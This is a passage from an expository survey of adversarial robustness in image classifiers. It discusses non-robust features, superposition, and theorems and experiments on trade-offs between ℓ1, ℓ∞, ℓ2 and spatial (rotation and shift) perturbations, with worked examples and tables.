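Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, extended the idea from single coordinates to any function of the input. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a real number to each input, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[ y f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

and γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

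E[ min over δ in S of y f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but fails the second even for γ = 0.

The perturbation set S appears in the second condition, so a feature can change category when S changes. In the example above, x₀ has a usefulness of 0.90, which falls to 0.84 under the ℓ∞ attack and to −1.10 under the ℓ1 attack. The sum, scaled to variance one, starts at 0.95 and falls to −0.95 under the ℓ∞ attack but only to 0.94 under the ℓ1 attack. A negative value means the attacked feature points, on average, to the wrong label.

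Nakkiran (2019) argues in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that the definition is vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on all the data. For instance, let g(x) equal x₀ when x₀ is exactly 1 or −1, and −x₀ otherwise. On unaltered inputs g equals x₀, but the slightest change to x₀ flips the sign of g. Whether a classifier relies on robust features therefore depends on which functions it can represent and which ones training favours, as well as on the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition admits some contrived features, but argue that such features could not have produced their experimental results.

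### When the data and the adversary measure distance differently

Ilyas and colleagues then study two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood and classifies x by the sign of the score x·(Σ⁻¹μ). If the coordinates are uncorrelated, each coordinate's weight is its entry in μ divided by its variance. A coordinate with little variance can therefore receive a large weight even when the class means are close together along it, and a small change to that coordinate has a large effect on the score.

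The data have their own measure of distance, the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a step as long if the inputs rarely vary that much in its direction. The adversary measures steps by ordinary ℓ2 length. Ilyas and colleagues quantify the mismatch for an adversary who tries to make an input look unlikely for its class, subject to a penalty of strength C on the size of the change. If the variances are σ₁, …, σ_d and C is large enough, the adversary raises the expected loss by

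sum over i of ( Cσᵢ / (Cσᵢ − 1) )² − d.

For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when all the variances are equal. With two coordinates and C = 4, variances of 1 and 1 give an increase of 1.56, while variances of 1.5 and 0.5 give 3.44. Almost all of the difference comes from the coordinate with low variance.

A different way of measuring the adversary's changes can reverse this ranking. If the penalty is three times as strong for changes to the second coordinate, the factor C for that coordinate is 12 instead of 4. The increase is then 0.97 for the equal variances and 0.88 for the unequal ones, so the data that were more vulnerable before are now slightly less vulnerable. The formula applies only to penalties that are quadratic in the change, so it doesn't cover the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. These norms also treat all coordinates alike, so the mismatch depends on how the information about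 the label is spread over the coordinates, as in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues.

Adversarial training in this model leaves the estimated means unchanged but increases the estimated variances. For small budgets, a true variance σ becomes

σ/2 + 1/λ + √(σ/λ + σ²/4),

where λ falls as the budget grows. If 1/λ = 0.1, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19 and a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137. The weight on the first coordinate falls by about a sixth, and the weight on the second falls to less than a tenth of its former value. The learner treats the brittle coordinate as noisier than it really is. This result is for a slightly simplified problem that approaches the original as the number of dimensions grows. The model also measures likelihood rather than classification errors. The formula for the increase in loss doesn't even contain μ, so it can't say how many labels an attack would change.

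### The experiments of 2019

To find out whether real images contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images with apparently wrong labels. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a target class and changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5 so that an ordinary network would assign it to that class. They then labeled the image with the target class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on this data and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled images.

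With random target classes, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every class had a fixed wrong target, so a network that learned from the visible content would be systematically wrong, but accuracy still reached 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones. When Ilyas and colleagues generated the changes with an adversarially trained network instead, the CIFAR-10 figures fell to 25.2% and 5.8%.

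Some of the success with random targets may come from faint robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributes at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to this leakage. With fixed targets, the robust features point to the wrong class, so leakage can't easily explain the 43.7%.

The second experiment tried to remove the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues took a network trained against ℓ2 attacks and recorded the values in its last internal layer for each training image. Starting from an unrelated image, they adjusted the pixels until it produced nearly the same values in that layer, then gave it the training image's label. Ordinary training on these "robustified" images produced a partly robust network, as the accuracies on unmodified CIFAR-10 test images show.

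| Training | Clean | ℓ2 attack of 0.25 | ℓ2 attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Both experiments used only ℓ2 perturbations. They support the claim that images contain useful features that small ℓ2 changes can reverse, but they don't test whether different features would be robust under another norm.

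Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, come closer to such a test. They built one version of CIFAR-10 from a network robust to ℓ2 changes and another from a network robust to ℓ∞ changes. Networks trained on these versions with ordinary training reached 18.9% and 14.1% accuracy, respectively, under an ℓ2 attack of 0.5. The gap is in the expected direction but small, and the two source networks may also have differed in overall quality.

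Training on the robustified images also gives much less protection against stronger attacks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the experiment with ℓ∞ attacks. At a budget of 3/255, the network trained on robustified images kept 42.2% accuracy, against 83.2% for adversarial training. At 8/255 the figures were 2.0% and 61.6%. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 also changed the outputs of other networks trained on the same images, which suggests that the networks had learned non-robust features again. Crawford and colleagues conclude that features depend on how a network processes the input as well as on the dataset. If so, training a network on images that contain suitable features isn't enough to make it robust to two perturbation types.

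### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples don't depend on useful features. He searched for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 that fooled one network but left ten others, trained from different random starting points, with the correct answer. The attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. It transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, while a standard attack transferred 52.1% of the time. He also repeated the experiment with fixed wrong targets. Accuracy on the true labels was 23.7% with standard changes but 2.5% with his, because the new network had learned the wrong labels from the visible content.

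He also constructed a task without any apparent non-robust features. The images are almost uniformly black or white, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate the two kinds of image even under ℓ∞ changes of 0.9. A neural network was also robust after a single pass through the data. But after it was trained to fit nearly all of the 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 could make it misclassify almost every test image.

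In Nakkiran's task, the sign of the sum of all pixel values is also robust to ℓ1 changes of more than 2,700, so one simple rule is robust in both norms. If a trained network did well against one type of perturbation and badly against the other, the cause would be overfitting, and better training could remove the conflict. Ilyas and colleagues, who had never claimed that non-robust features cause all adversarial examples, replied that fixing bugs such as overfitting would still leave the vulnerability that comes from useful but non-robust features.

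Both causes can operate in the same network, at different budgets. Crawford and colleagues measured how much each successful attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network changed the average output of four similar networks. At an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks changed that output less than a tenth as much as replacing the image with one from the target class would. At 8/255, only 0.2% had so little effect. A conflict between two perturbation types could therefore have one cause at small budgets and another at large ones.

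Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, attribute the problem to images that lie outside the data distribution. They generated 66 million drawings of curves and trained a network to recognise which curves cross themselves. It was 98.75% accurate on new drawings, but barely visible ℓ2 changes to the pixels reduced this to 12.86%. When the attack could change only the underlying curve, so that every altered image was still a possible drawing, accuracy never fell below 94.8%. On this account, the data do little to determine how a network classifies attacked images. Robustness to two perturbation types need not conflict if they lead to different regions outside the data, since a flexible enough network could learn the right answer in both.

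Another reply in the 2019 debate treated non-robust features as one case of a broader problem, in which models learn superficial patterns that fail when conditions change. On this view, adversarial training may only replace one set of superficial patterns with another. It made models more resistant to fine-grained noise but reduced their accuracy in fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that small ℓp changes are a tiny part of what models should withstand. The fog result also fits their definition, because fog belongs to a different perturbation set, so a feature that survives every small pixel change may still fail in it.

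Li and colleagues question whether non-robust features are useful in any general sense. They trained networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, using three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's learned representation, and did the same for a network trained with labels. They divided each classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Attacks also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods. A conflict between perturbation types found in ordinary classifiers may therefore change or disappear under another training method. But even if a feature helps only ordinary classifiers, an attacker can still exploit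 it in them.

### Features that share dimensions

A newer explanation attributes adversarial vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In an image network, Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly and couldn't change it, so they couldn't determine how much of the vulnerability it causes.

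Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best ℓ2 attack for a linear network of this kind. It is proportional to Wᵀn, where the matrix W maps the input to the compressed layer and n is the difference between the directions for the target class and the original class. In their experiments with up to 90 classes in 30 dimensions, attacks found by gradient descent had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction. They regard superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability.

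Since Wᵀn acts as the weight vector of a linear classifier, the dual-norm formula also applies to other attacks. Suppose a score has a weight of 1 on its own coordinate and, through interference, weights of 0.05 on each of 99 others. Without interference, a change of size ε in any of the three norms could move the score by at most ε. With it, an ℓ∞ change can move the score by up to 5.95ε and an ℓ2 change by up to 1.12ε, while the limit for an ℓ1 change is still ε. Removing the interference would therefore make the score much less vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks and no more vulnerable to ℓ1 attacks. But a network with less superposition can represent fewer features, and if it dropped the ones that protected it against ℓ1 changes, a conflict between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness could return.

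## Can any classifier resist both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations?

On the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier can rely on one strong coordinate, which withstands small ℓ∞ changes, or on the sum of many weak ones, which withstands small ℓ1 changes. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, at certain perturbation budgets, no classifier, even one that combines the two approaches, does better than guessing against both kinds of change.

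### The theorem and its proof

As before, the strong coordinate x₀ equals the label y with probability p₀, and each of the d weak coordinates has mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d. Let S∞ contain every change with an ℓ∞ size of at most 2η, and S₁ every change with an ℓ1 size of at most 2. Then every classifier f satisfies

½ [R(f; S∞) + R(f; S₁)] ≥ ½.

A classifier that always answers +1 has a risk of one half under each attack, so the bound is tight. S∞ and S₁ are therefore mutually exclusive on this distribution. For C classes, Tramèr and Boneh define mutual exclusivity with a risk threshold of 1/C, which equals the risk of guessing only when C is 2. With ten equally common classes, the threshold is 0.1, but guessing has a risk of 0.9.

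The proof uses only one attack of each type. The ℓ∞ adversary changes only the weak coordinates, subtracting 2yη from each to move its mean from yη to −yη. The ℓ1 adversary changes only x₀, replacing it with −x₀, a change of size 2. The table shows which label each part of the input indicates after each attack.

| True label | Attack | Label indicated by x₀ | Label indicated by the weak coordinates |
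|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | ℓ∞ | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | ℓ1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | ℓ∞ | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | ℓ1 | −1 | +1 |

Inputs in the first two rows have exactly the same distribution, although their true labels differ. The same is true of the last two rows. Let a be the probability that f answers +1 on an input from the first two rows, and b the probability that it answers +1 on an input from the last two. Under the ℓ∞ attack, f is wrong with probability 1 − a on positive inputs and b on negative ones. Under the ℓ1 attack, it is wrong with probability 1 − b on positive inputs and a on negative ones. The two error rates are

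(1 − a + b)/2 and (1 − b + a)/2,

which sum to 1 whatever a and b are. Adversarial risk counts the worst change in each set, so it is at least as high as the error rate under these particular attacks, and the two risks sum to at least 1.

More training data or a larger network wouldn't help, because the proof holds for any classifier f. Giving the classifier the attack type as an input would help a great deal, since it could then use x₀ under ℓ∞ attack and the sum under ℓ1 attack.

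For example, let d = 10,000, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.977. Then η = 0.02, the budgets are 0.04 and 2, and x₀ and the sum are equally accurate on unaltered inputs. The third classifier in the table combines these two features and outputs the sign of 3 × sign(x₀) + 0.02 × (sum of the weak coordinates).

| Classifier | Clean error | ℓ∞ risk | ℓ1 risk | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 2.3% | 2.3% | 100% | 51.1% |
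| Sign of the sum | 2.3% | 97.7% | 2.4% | 50.1% |
| Combination | 0.7% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 50.5% |
| Always +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The combination makes the fewest errors on unaltered inputs, but under attack it only divides the errors differently between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations. The first three averages are slightly above 50% because a worst-case adversary is a little stronger than the one in the proof. The proof's adversary replaces x₀ with −x₀ on every input, which corrects x₀ on the 2.3% of inputs where it was wrong to begin with, while a worst-case adversary leaves those inputs alone.

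### When two perturbation sets conflict

The proof depends little on norms. Two perturbation sets conflict when perturbing class A with the first and class B with the second can produce the same distribution of inputs. Any answer a classifier gives to an input from that distribution is wrong for one of the classes, so its error rate on A under the first attack and its error rate on B under the second add up to at least 1.

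If the classes are equally common, one such match implies that the union risk is at least one half, but only that the average risk is at least one quarter. The stronger bound on average risk also needs the reverse match, in which the first set moves B and the second moves A. For norm balls, the reverse match always exists, because a norm ball contains −δ whenever it contains δ, and x_A + r = x_B + r′ implies x_A − r′ = x_B − r. It may not exist for perturbations that work in only one direction, such as adding keywords to a PDF file without removing any.

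*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) turns the same idea into an exact formula for a single perturbation set. Two inputs can collide if allowed changes can turn both into the same point. Suppose every input of one class is paired with an input of the other, and m is the largest fraction of pairs that can collide under any such pairing. The lowest adversarial risk of any classifier is then m/2.

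With S∞ ∪ S₁ as the perturbation set, we get the lowest possible union risk. On the distribution above, we can pair each positive input (x₀, z), where z stands for the weak coordinates, with the negative input (−x₀, z − 2η). An ℓ∞ perturbation of the first and an ℓ1 perturbation of the second turn both into (x₀, z − 2η). This holds for every pair, so m = 1.

With more than two classes, the lowest risk also depends on how many classes can have inputs perturbed to the same point. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) considers three equally likely inputs from different classes. The lowest error rate is 1/2 if any two of them, but not all three, can be perturbed to the same point, and 2/3 if all three can. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach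 from error rate to training losses such as cross-entropy.

### What happens at smaller budgets

An ℓ∞ budget of 2η is exactly enough to turn one class's weak coordinates into the other's. Suppose the budget is only cη, with c below 2. The two distributions that coincided in the proof now differ by (2 − c)η in each weak coordinate, which amounts to (2 − c)α standard deviations over all d of them. Even the best test for telling apart two normal distributions g standard deviations apart has an error rate of Φ(−g/2), so the average risk is at least

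Φ(−(2 − c)α/2).

Tramèr and Boneh introduced the combined classifier to show that the trade-off can be reduced. For c = 1.5 and an ℓ1 budget of 3, they put its union risk at no more than 35%, while no linear classifier has a union risk below 50%. It does better because it uses only the sign of x₀. However far an ℓ1 adversary moves x₀, the score drops by at most 6, and the rest of the ℓ1 budget has almost no effect on the weak coordinates. Replacing the weight of 3 with 2c adapts the classifier to other ℓ∞ budgets. The table gives results for the numerical example with an ℓ1 budget of 2.

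| ℓ∞ budget | Lower bound on every classifier's average risk | Union risk of the adapted classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 50.0% | 51.5% |
| 0.03 | 30.9% | 32.8% |
| 0.02 | 15.9% | 17.7% |
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 7.4% |

Halving the ℓ∞ budget therefore removes about two thirds of the unavoidable risk, and the adapted classifier comes close to the bound throughout.

Reducing the ℓ1 budget has a far more abrupt effect. If it falls from 2 to 1.9, an ℓ1 adversary can raise x₀ from −1 to at most 0.9, while an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.04 can't lower it from 1 to below 0.96. A classifier can exploit this gap by using the sign of x₀ when |x₀| is at least 0.96 and the sign of the sum otherwise, which keeps its union risk below 5%.

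This cliff exists only because x₀ takes just two values. In a variant that Tramèr and Boneh use for rotations, x₀ is normal with mean y and standard deviation 1/α. An ℓ1 budget of b then leaves a gap of about (2 − b)α standard deviations, so the risk declines gradually, as it does for ℓ∞. With α = 2 and the full ℓ∞ budget, an ℓ1 budget of 1 still forces an average risk of at least 15.9%.

### Why ℓ2 behaves differently

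Each adversary in the theorem is weak on its own. In the numerical example, the sign of x₀ keeps its 2.3% error rate for any ℓ∞ budget below 1, and the sign of the sum beats guessing for any ℓ1 budget below 200. Yet an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 and an ℓ1 budget of 2 are enough to defeat every classifier that must resist both attacks. With a million weak coordinates and the same α, the required ℓ∞ budget falls to 0.004, while the sign of the sum beats guessing for any ℓ1 budget below 2,000.

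An ℓ2 adversary gains nothing from the extra coordinates. Shifting all the weak coordinates by 2η is an ℓ2 change of size 2α, which is 4 here for any d. But setting x₀ to zero and subtracting yη from each weak coordinate already defeats every classifier, because it gives both classes the same distribution, and its ℓ2 size is only √(1 + α²), or about 2.24. No classifier can withstand an ℓ2 budget of 4 even without an ℓ1 attack, so there is no conflict between the two types to explain.

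The theorem also holds with ℓ2 in place of ℓ1, because replacing x₀ with −x₀ is a change of size 2 in every norm. No classifier beats guessing on average against an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ∞ budget of 2η. This is a real conflict only if a classifier could resist each type of attack separately, which depends on α. At α = 2, the ℓ2 attack alone reduces the accuracy of the sum to 50%. At α = 4, a classifier could resist either type separately, because the sum keeps 97.7% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack and x₀ is safe from the ℓ∞ attack.

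Tramèr and Boneh extend the theorem to every dual pair ℓp and ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p is below 2. The size of the perturbation needed to shift the weak coordinates grows with d in the ℓp norm and shrinks at the same rate in the ℓq norm. In the numerical example, the sizes are 400 and 0.04 for ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but 40 and 0.4 for ℓ4/3 and ℓ4. Both sizes equal 2α at p = 2, so pairs close to ℓ2 need many more dimensions for an equally sharp conflict. The dual-norm penalty explains this conflict for linear classifiers, while the theorem applies to all classifiers, but only on one distribution.

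### An earlier result with concentric spheres

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, compare ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on a different problem, where the two classes lie on concentric spheres with radii r₁ < r₂. For each norm, they take the decision boundary to be the set of points equally far from both spheres. In the ℓ2 norm, this is the sphere halfway between them.

In the ℓ∞ norm, all points within a given distance of a centre form a cube. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell rest a cube on the top of the inner sphere and enlarge it until its upper corners touch the outer one. The cube's centre is then equally far from both spheres, so it lies on the ℓ∞ boundary. In n dimensions, the distance Δ from this centre to the inner sphere satisfies

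(n − 1)Δ² + (r₁ + 2Δ)² = r₂².

For radii of 1 and 3, Δ is 0.26 in 100 dimensions and 0.028 in 10,000. An ℓ2 change slightly larger than Δ is therefore enough to cross the ℓ∞ boundary from the top of the inner sphere, while the halfway sphere withstands every ℓ2 change below 1. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that, in general, no single boundary is optimally robust in all norms.

Their example doesn't quite support that conclusion. An ℓ∞ change of size ε has an ℓ2 size of at most ε√n, so the halfway sphere also withstands every ℓ∞ change below 1/√n. No boundary can guarantee more, because it has to pass between the spheres, which are only 2/√n apart in the ℓ∞ norm along the diagonal. The halfway sphere therefore gives the best possible guarantee in both norms, and choosing the ℓ∞ boundary instead reduces ℓ2 robustness without improving the ℓ∞ guarantee.

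Mądry and colleagues trained a network against ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Schott and colleagues found that its accuracy fell to 35% under ℓ2 attacks and wrote that the defence "overfits" to the ℓ∞ norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replied that the network had done exactly what it was trained to do. That is a fair description of the network, but on the concentric spheres a different boundary would have been robust under both norms.

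### Is the distribution too artificial?

An obvious objection to Tramèr and Boneh's theorem is that they chose a convenient distribution and set the budgets just high enough for the attacks to succeed. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* raises a similar objection to the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which also needs an ℓ∞ budget of at least 2η. The classes in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution overlap, whereas any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some coordinate, about seven times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

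That measurement isn't enough for a pair of perturbation types, because two images can collide if an ℓ∞ change and an ℓ1 change together make up the difference between them. An ℓ1 budget of 12 could remove a difference of 0.212 from more than fifty coordinates, and the ℓ∞ adversary would then only have to remove the small differences elsewhere.

Distances in the ℓ2 norm give a better answer. Dai and colleagues estimated the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on the CIFAR-10 training images under ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 2. Their estimate was zero, although the best model with proven guarantees had an error rate of 80%. Practically all pairs of training images with different labels must therefore be more than 4 apart in ℓ2 distance.

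Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiments used budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 2000/255, or about 7.8, for ℓ1. An ℓ∞ change of that size has an ℓ2 size of at most 0.87. An ℓ1 change has an ℓ2 size of at most 2.80, because no pixel value can change by more than 1. One change of each kind can therefore cover an ℓ2 distance of at most 3.67, and two ℓ1 changes can cover at most 3.96. Some classifier therefore resists both attacks on practically every training image, so the collisions in the theorem can't explain a conflict there. At the larger budgets of 8/255 and 12, the distance could reach 5.2, and this argument no longer rules out collisions. It also doesn't show how such a classifier would perform on new images.

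Tramèr and Boneh defend their distribution as a simple setting whose provable trade-offs correspond to ones they observe in trained networks. The match is closer in direction than in size, since their best CIFAR-10 network against both attacks was only about five percentage points less accurate than they would expect without a trade-off. One of their conference reviewers noticed that the trade-off was weaker on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and doubted that the hypothesis behind the distribution was enough to explain it. *RAMP* (2024) still treats trade-offs among ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 as a problem to solve, but attributes them to differences between the sets of attacked images that a network learns from. In the theorem, the conflict arises because attacked inputs from opposite classes look the same.

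## Why does resistance to small pixel noise conflict with resistance to rotations and shifts?

Rotations and shifts, which move the contents of an image, can conflict with ℓ∞ changes for the same reason as ℓ1 changes do.

### The first measurements

In a paper first posted in December 2017, Engstrom and colleagues tested networks on a grid of 775 combinations of shifts up to three pixels and rotations up to 30°. The table gives percentage accuracy under the worst shift, the worst rotation and the worst combination of the two.

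| Dataset and training | Clean | Shift | Rotation | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3 | 89.8 | 71.0 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, against ℓ∞ | 98.7 | 34.1 | 72.0 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6 | 66.2 | 24.7 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, against ℓ∞ | 80.2 | 59.0 | 21.0 | 6.0 |

On MNIST, training against ℓ∞ noise made the network far more vulnerable to shifts while leaving clean accuracy almost unchanged. The CIFAR-10 results are less clear. Accuracy under shifts and under rotations both fell, but the loss of clean accuracy accounts for both falls. As a share of clean accuracy, accuracy under shifts went from 71% to 74% and accuracy under rotations from 27% to 26%. Accuracy under the worst combination of the two rose, as it did in Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 networks (from 5.9% to about 9%). Engstrom and colleagues concluded that robustness to pixel noise and robustness to shifts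 and rotations are largely unrelated. However, the later CIFAR-10 experiment by Rowe and colleagues found a larger drop than the loss of clean accuracy could explain.

The result also depends on how one searches for the worst rotation. Engstrom and colleagues found that following the gradient often leads to a poor local maximum of the loss. On MNIST, a gradient attack left the ordinary network with 79.8% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one with 81.2%, so the conflict does not appear under this attack.

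### Hiding the strong coordinate

Tramèr and Boneh proved that a conflict is nearly unavoidable on their distribution with one strong coordinate x₀ and d weak ones. They arrange the coordinates on a grid, like pixels. All the weak coordinates have the same distribution, so rearranging them changes nothing, and a rotation or shift matters only because it moves x₀. The spatial adversary can move x₀ to any of N places. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49. With S∞ for the ℓ∞ changes of at most 2η and S_RT for the spatial changes, every classifier f satisfies

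½ [R(f; S∞) + R(f; S_RT)] ≥ ½ − O(1/√N),

where O(1/√N) is a term no larger than some constant divided by √N.

The theorem uses the variant in which x₀ is normal with standard deviation 1/α. If x₀ were always exactly 1 or −1, a classifier could look for that exact value in all N places.

For a positive input with α = 2, x₀ is usually between 0.5 and 1.5, while the weak coordinates have means near zero and standard deviation 1. About eight of the 48 weak coordinates within reach exceed 1 by chance, so x₀ doesn't stand out once it is among them. About eight others lie below −1, and the adversary can put one of these where x₀ used to be. The input then seems to have a strong coordinate that indicates −1, while its weak coordinates still indicate +1. An ℓ∞ attack on a negative input produces almost the same distribution, because it leaves x₀ near −1 and reverses the means of the weak coordinates.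 A classifier can't give the right answer in both cases. The two distributions don't match exactly because the adversary has only N values to choose from, but the match improves as N grows.

A classifier can resist the spatial adversary by ignoring all N places and summing the other weak coordinates. But this means it doesn't use x₀, the only coordinate that a small ℓ∞ change can't reverse. With d = 10,000, this classifier has a risk of 2.3% under spatial attack and 97.7% under ℓ∞ attack. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₀ has a risk of 2.7% under ℓ∞ attack and almost 100% under spatial attack.

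Tramèr and Boneh estimate by simulation that, for N = 49, α = 2 and at least 200 weak coordinates, every classifier has an average risk of at least about 42.5%, although separate classifiers can keep each risk below 10%. For shifts of up to k pixels, √N is 2k + 1, so N = 49 corresponds to shifts of up to three pixels. If the gap between 42.5% and 50% shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, allowing shifts of up to seven pixels would roughly halve it.

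Real rotations and shifts leave traces that the theorem doesn't account for. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the software filled the empty corners and edges with black pixels. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a classifier could send images with such pixels to a model specialized for rotations and shifts and all others to one specialized for ℓ∞ noise, which would give the best possible average risk. Their network trained on both attacks didn't learn this rule. The conflict in average risk on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from a limitation of adversarial training, since the two kinds of attacked images can be told apart.

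### Random transformations

*Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) studies random rotations and shifts, which are closer to ordinary data augmentation than worst-case ones. Its model gives the weak coordinates different signs, so that rearranging them does matter. Coordinate t is normal with mean 2cₜy/√d and standard deviation 1, where cₜ is 1 or −1. The signs come from a cyclic code, a set of patterns in which shifting one pattern gives another that differs from it in many places. A random transformation shifts the weak coordinates around a circle and leaves x₀ fixed, like the centre pixel of a rotating image. For suitable parameters, the classifier that is most accurate on unshifted inputs gets at least 97% of them right, but at most 85% after a random shift.

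With p for the probability that x₀ equals y, and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/√d, Kamath and colleagues prove that

adversarial accuracy ≤ 1 − ((1 − p)/p) × spatial accuracy,

where spatial accuracy is accuracy after a random transformation. If p = 0.6, a classifier with 90% spatial accuracy has at most 40% adversarial accuracy. If p = 0.95, the bound is much weaker, and even 99% spatial accuracy allows 94.8% adversarial accuracy.

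Kamath and colleagues conclude that adversarial and spatial accuracy can't both be high, but this depends on p. The sign of x₀ is correct with probability p under the ℓ∞ attack and after every shift, so a classifier that uses only this sign has both accuracies equal to p. No classifier has an adversarial accuracy above p. A classifier needs the weak coordinates only to raise its spatial accuracy above p, and the ℓ∞ adversary can reverse them. This is the trade-off between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues found, and the proof applies their argument to each shift in turn. In Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, by contrast, the spatial adversary attacks x₀ itself.

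In experiments on four image datasets, Kamath and colleagues found that training with larger random rotations or shifts progressively lowered ℓ∞ robustness, and that training against larger ℓ∞ budgets progressively lowered robustness to random rotations and shifts. They mostly measured how often a prediction stayed the same, but their *Supplementary Material* gives accuracies for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Adding random rotations of up to 180° to its training raised spatial accuracy from 32.5% to 53.9% but lowered accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 from 45.1% to 33.1%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 79.6% to 54.3%. The network kept 57% of its clean accuracy under attack before the change and 61% after it, so its accuracy under attack fell because it had become worse at recognising images in general, not because it had become more fragile.

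### Classifiers that ignore position

In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) study linear classifiers that must give an image the same label as all its circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge return at the opposite one. They prove that, among these classifiers, the one with the widest gap between the classes gives every pixel the same weight, so it uses only the image's total brightness.

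In Singla and colleagues' example, each class has one image. One image is a white dot of value 1 and the other is a black dot of value −1, both on a grey background of zeros. Without the shift requirement, a classifier can ignore every pixel except the dot's. The table compares this classifier with one that meets the shift requirement, for images of 1,024 pixels. Singla and colleagues derive the ℓ2 result, and the dual-norm formula gives the others.

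| Classifier | Largest ℓ1 change withstood | Largest ℓ2 change withstood | Largest ℓ∞ change withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot's pixel only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total brightness | 1 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

In this example, making a linear classifier ignore position doesn't reduce its robustness to ℓ1 changes, but it removes almost all of its robustness to ℓ∞ changes, because evenly spread weights have a large ℓ1 norm. Shift invariance and training against ℓ1 changes both push the classifier toward evenly spread weights.

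A nonlinear classifier can avoid most of the loss of robustness. One such classifier adds an image's largest and smallest pixel values and takes the sign of the sum. Shifting the image doesn't change its output, and it withstands every ℓ∞ change below 0.5, however large the image is. No shift-invariant classifier can do better, because a white dot and a black dot in different places are only 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. The extreme fragility in the example therefore comes from combining shift invariance with a linear boundary.

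Trained networks may still learn that boundary. Singla and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network, which averages its responses over all positions, learns exactly the total-brightness rule from these two images. An ordinary convolutional network was about equally fragile in their experiment.

They also varied shift invariance within one architecture by changing how far each MNIST image wraps around at its edges. With more wrapping, the share of predictions unchanged by a random shift rose from 18% to 98%, and the more invariant networks were less robust to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Among larger networks, AlexNet was less shift-invariant and more robust than newer ones, but it also differs from them in many other ways.

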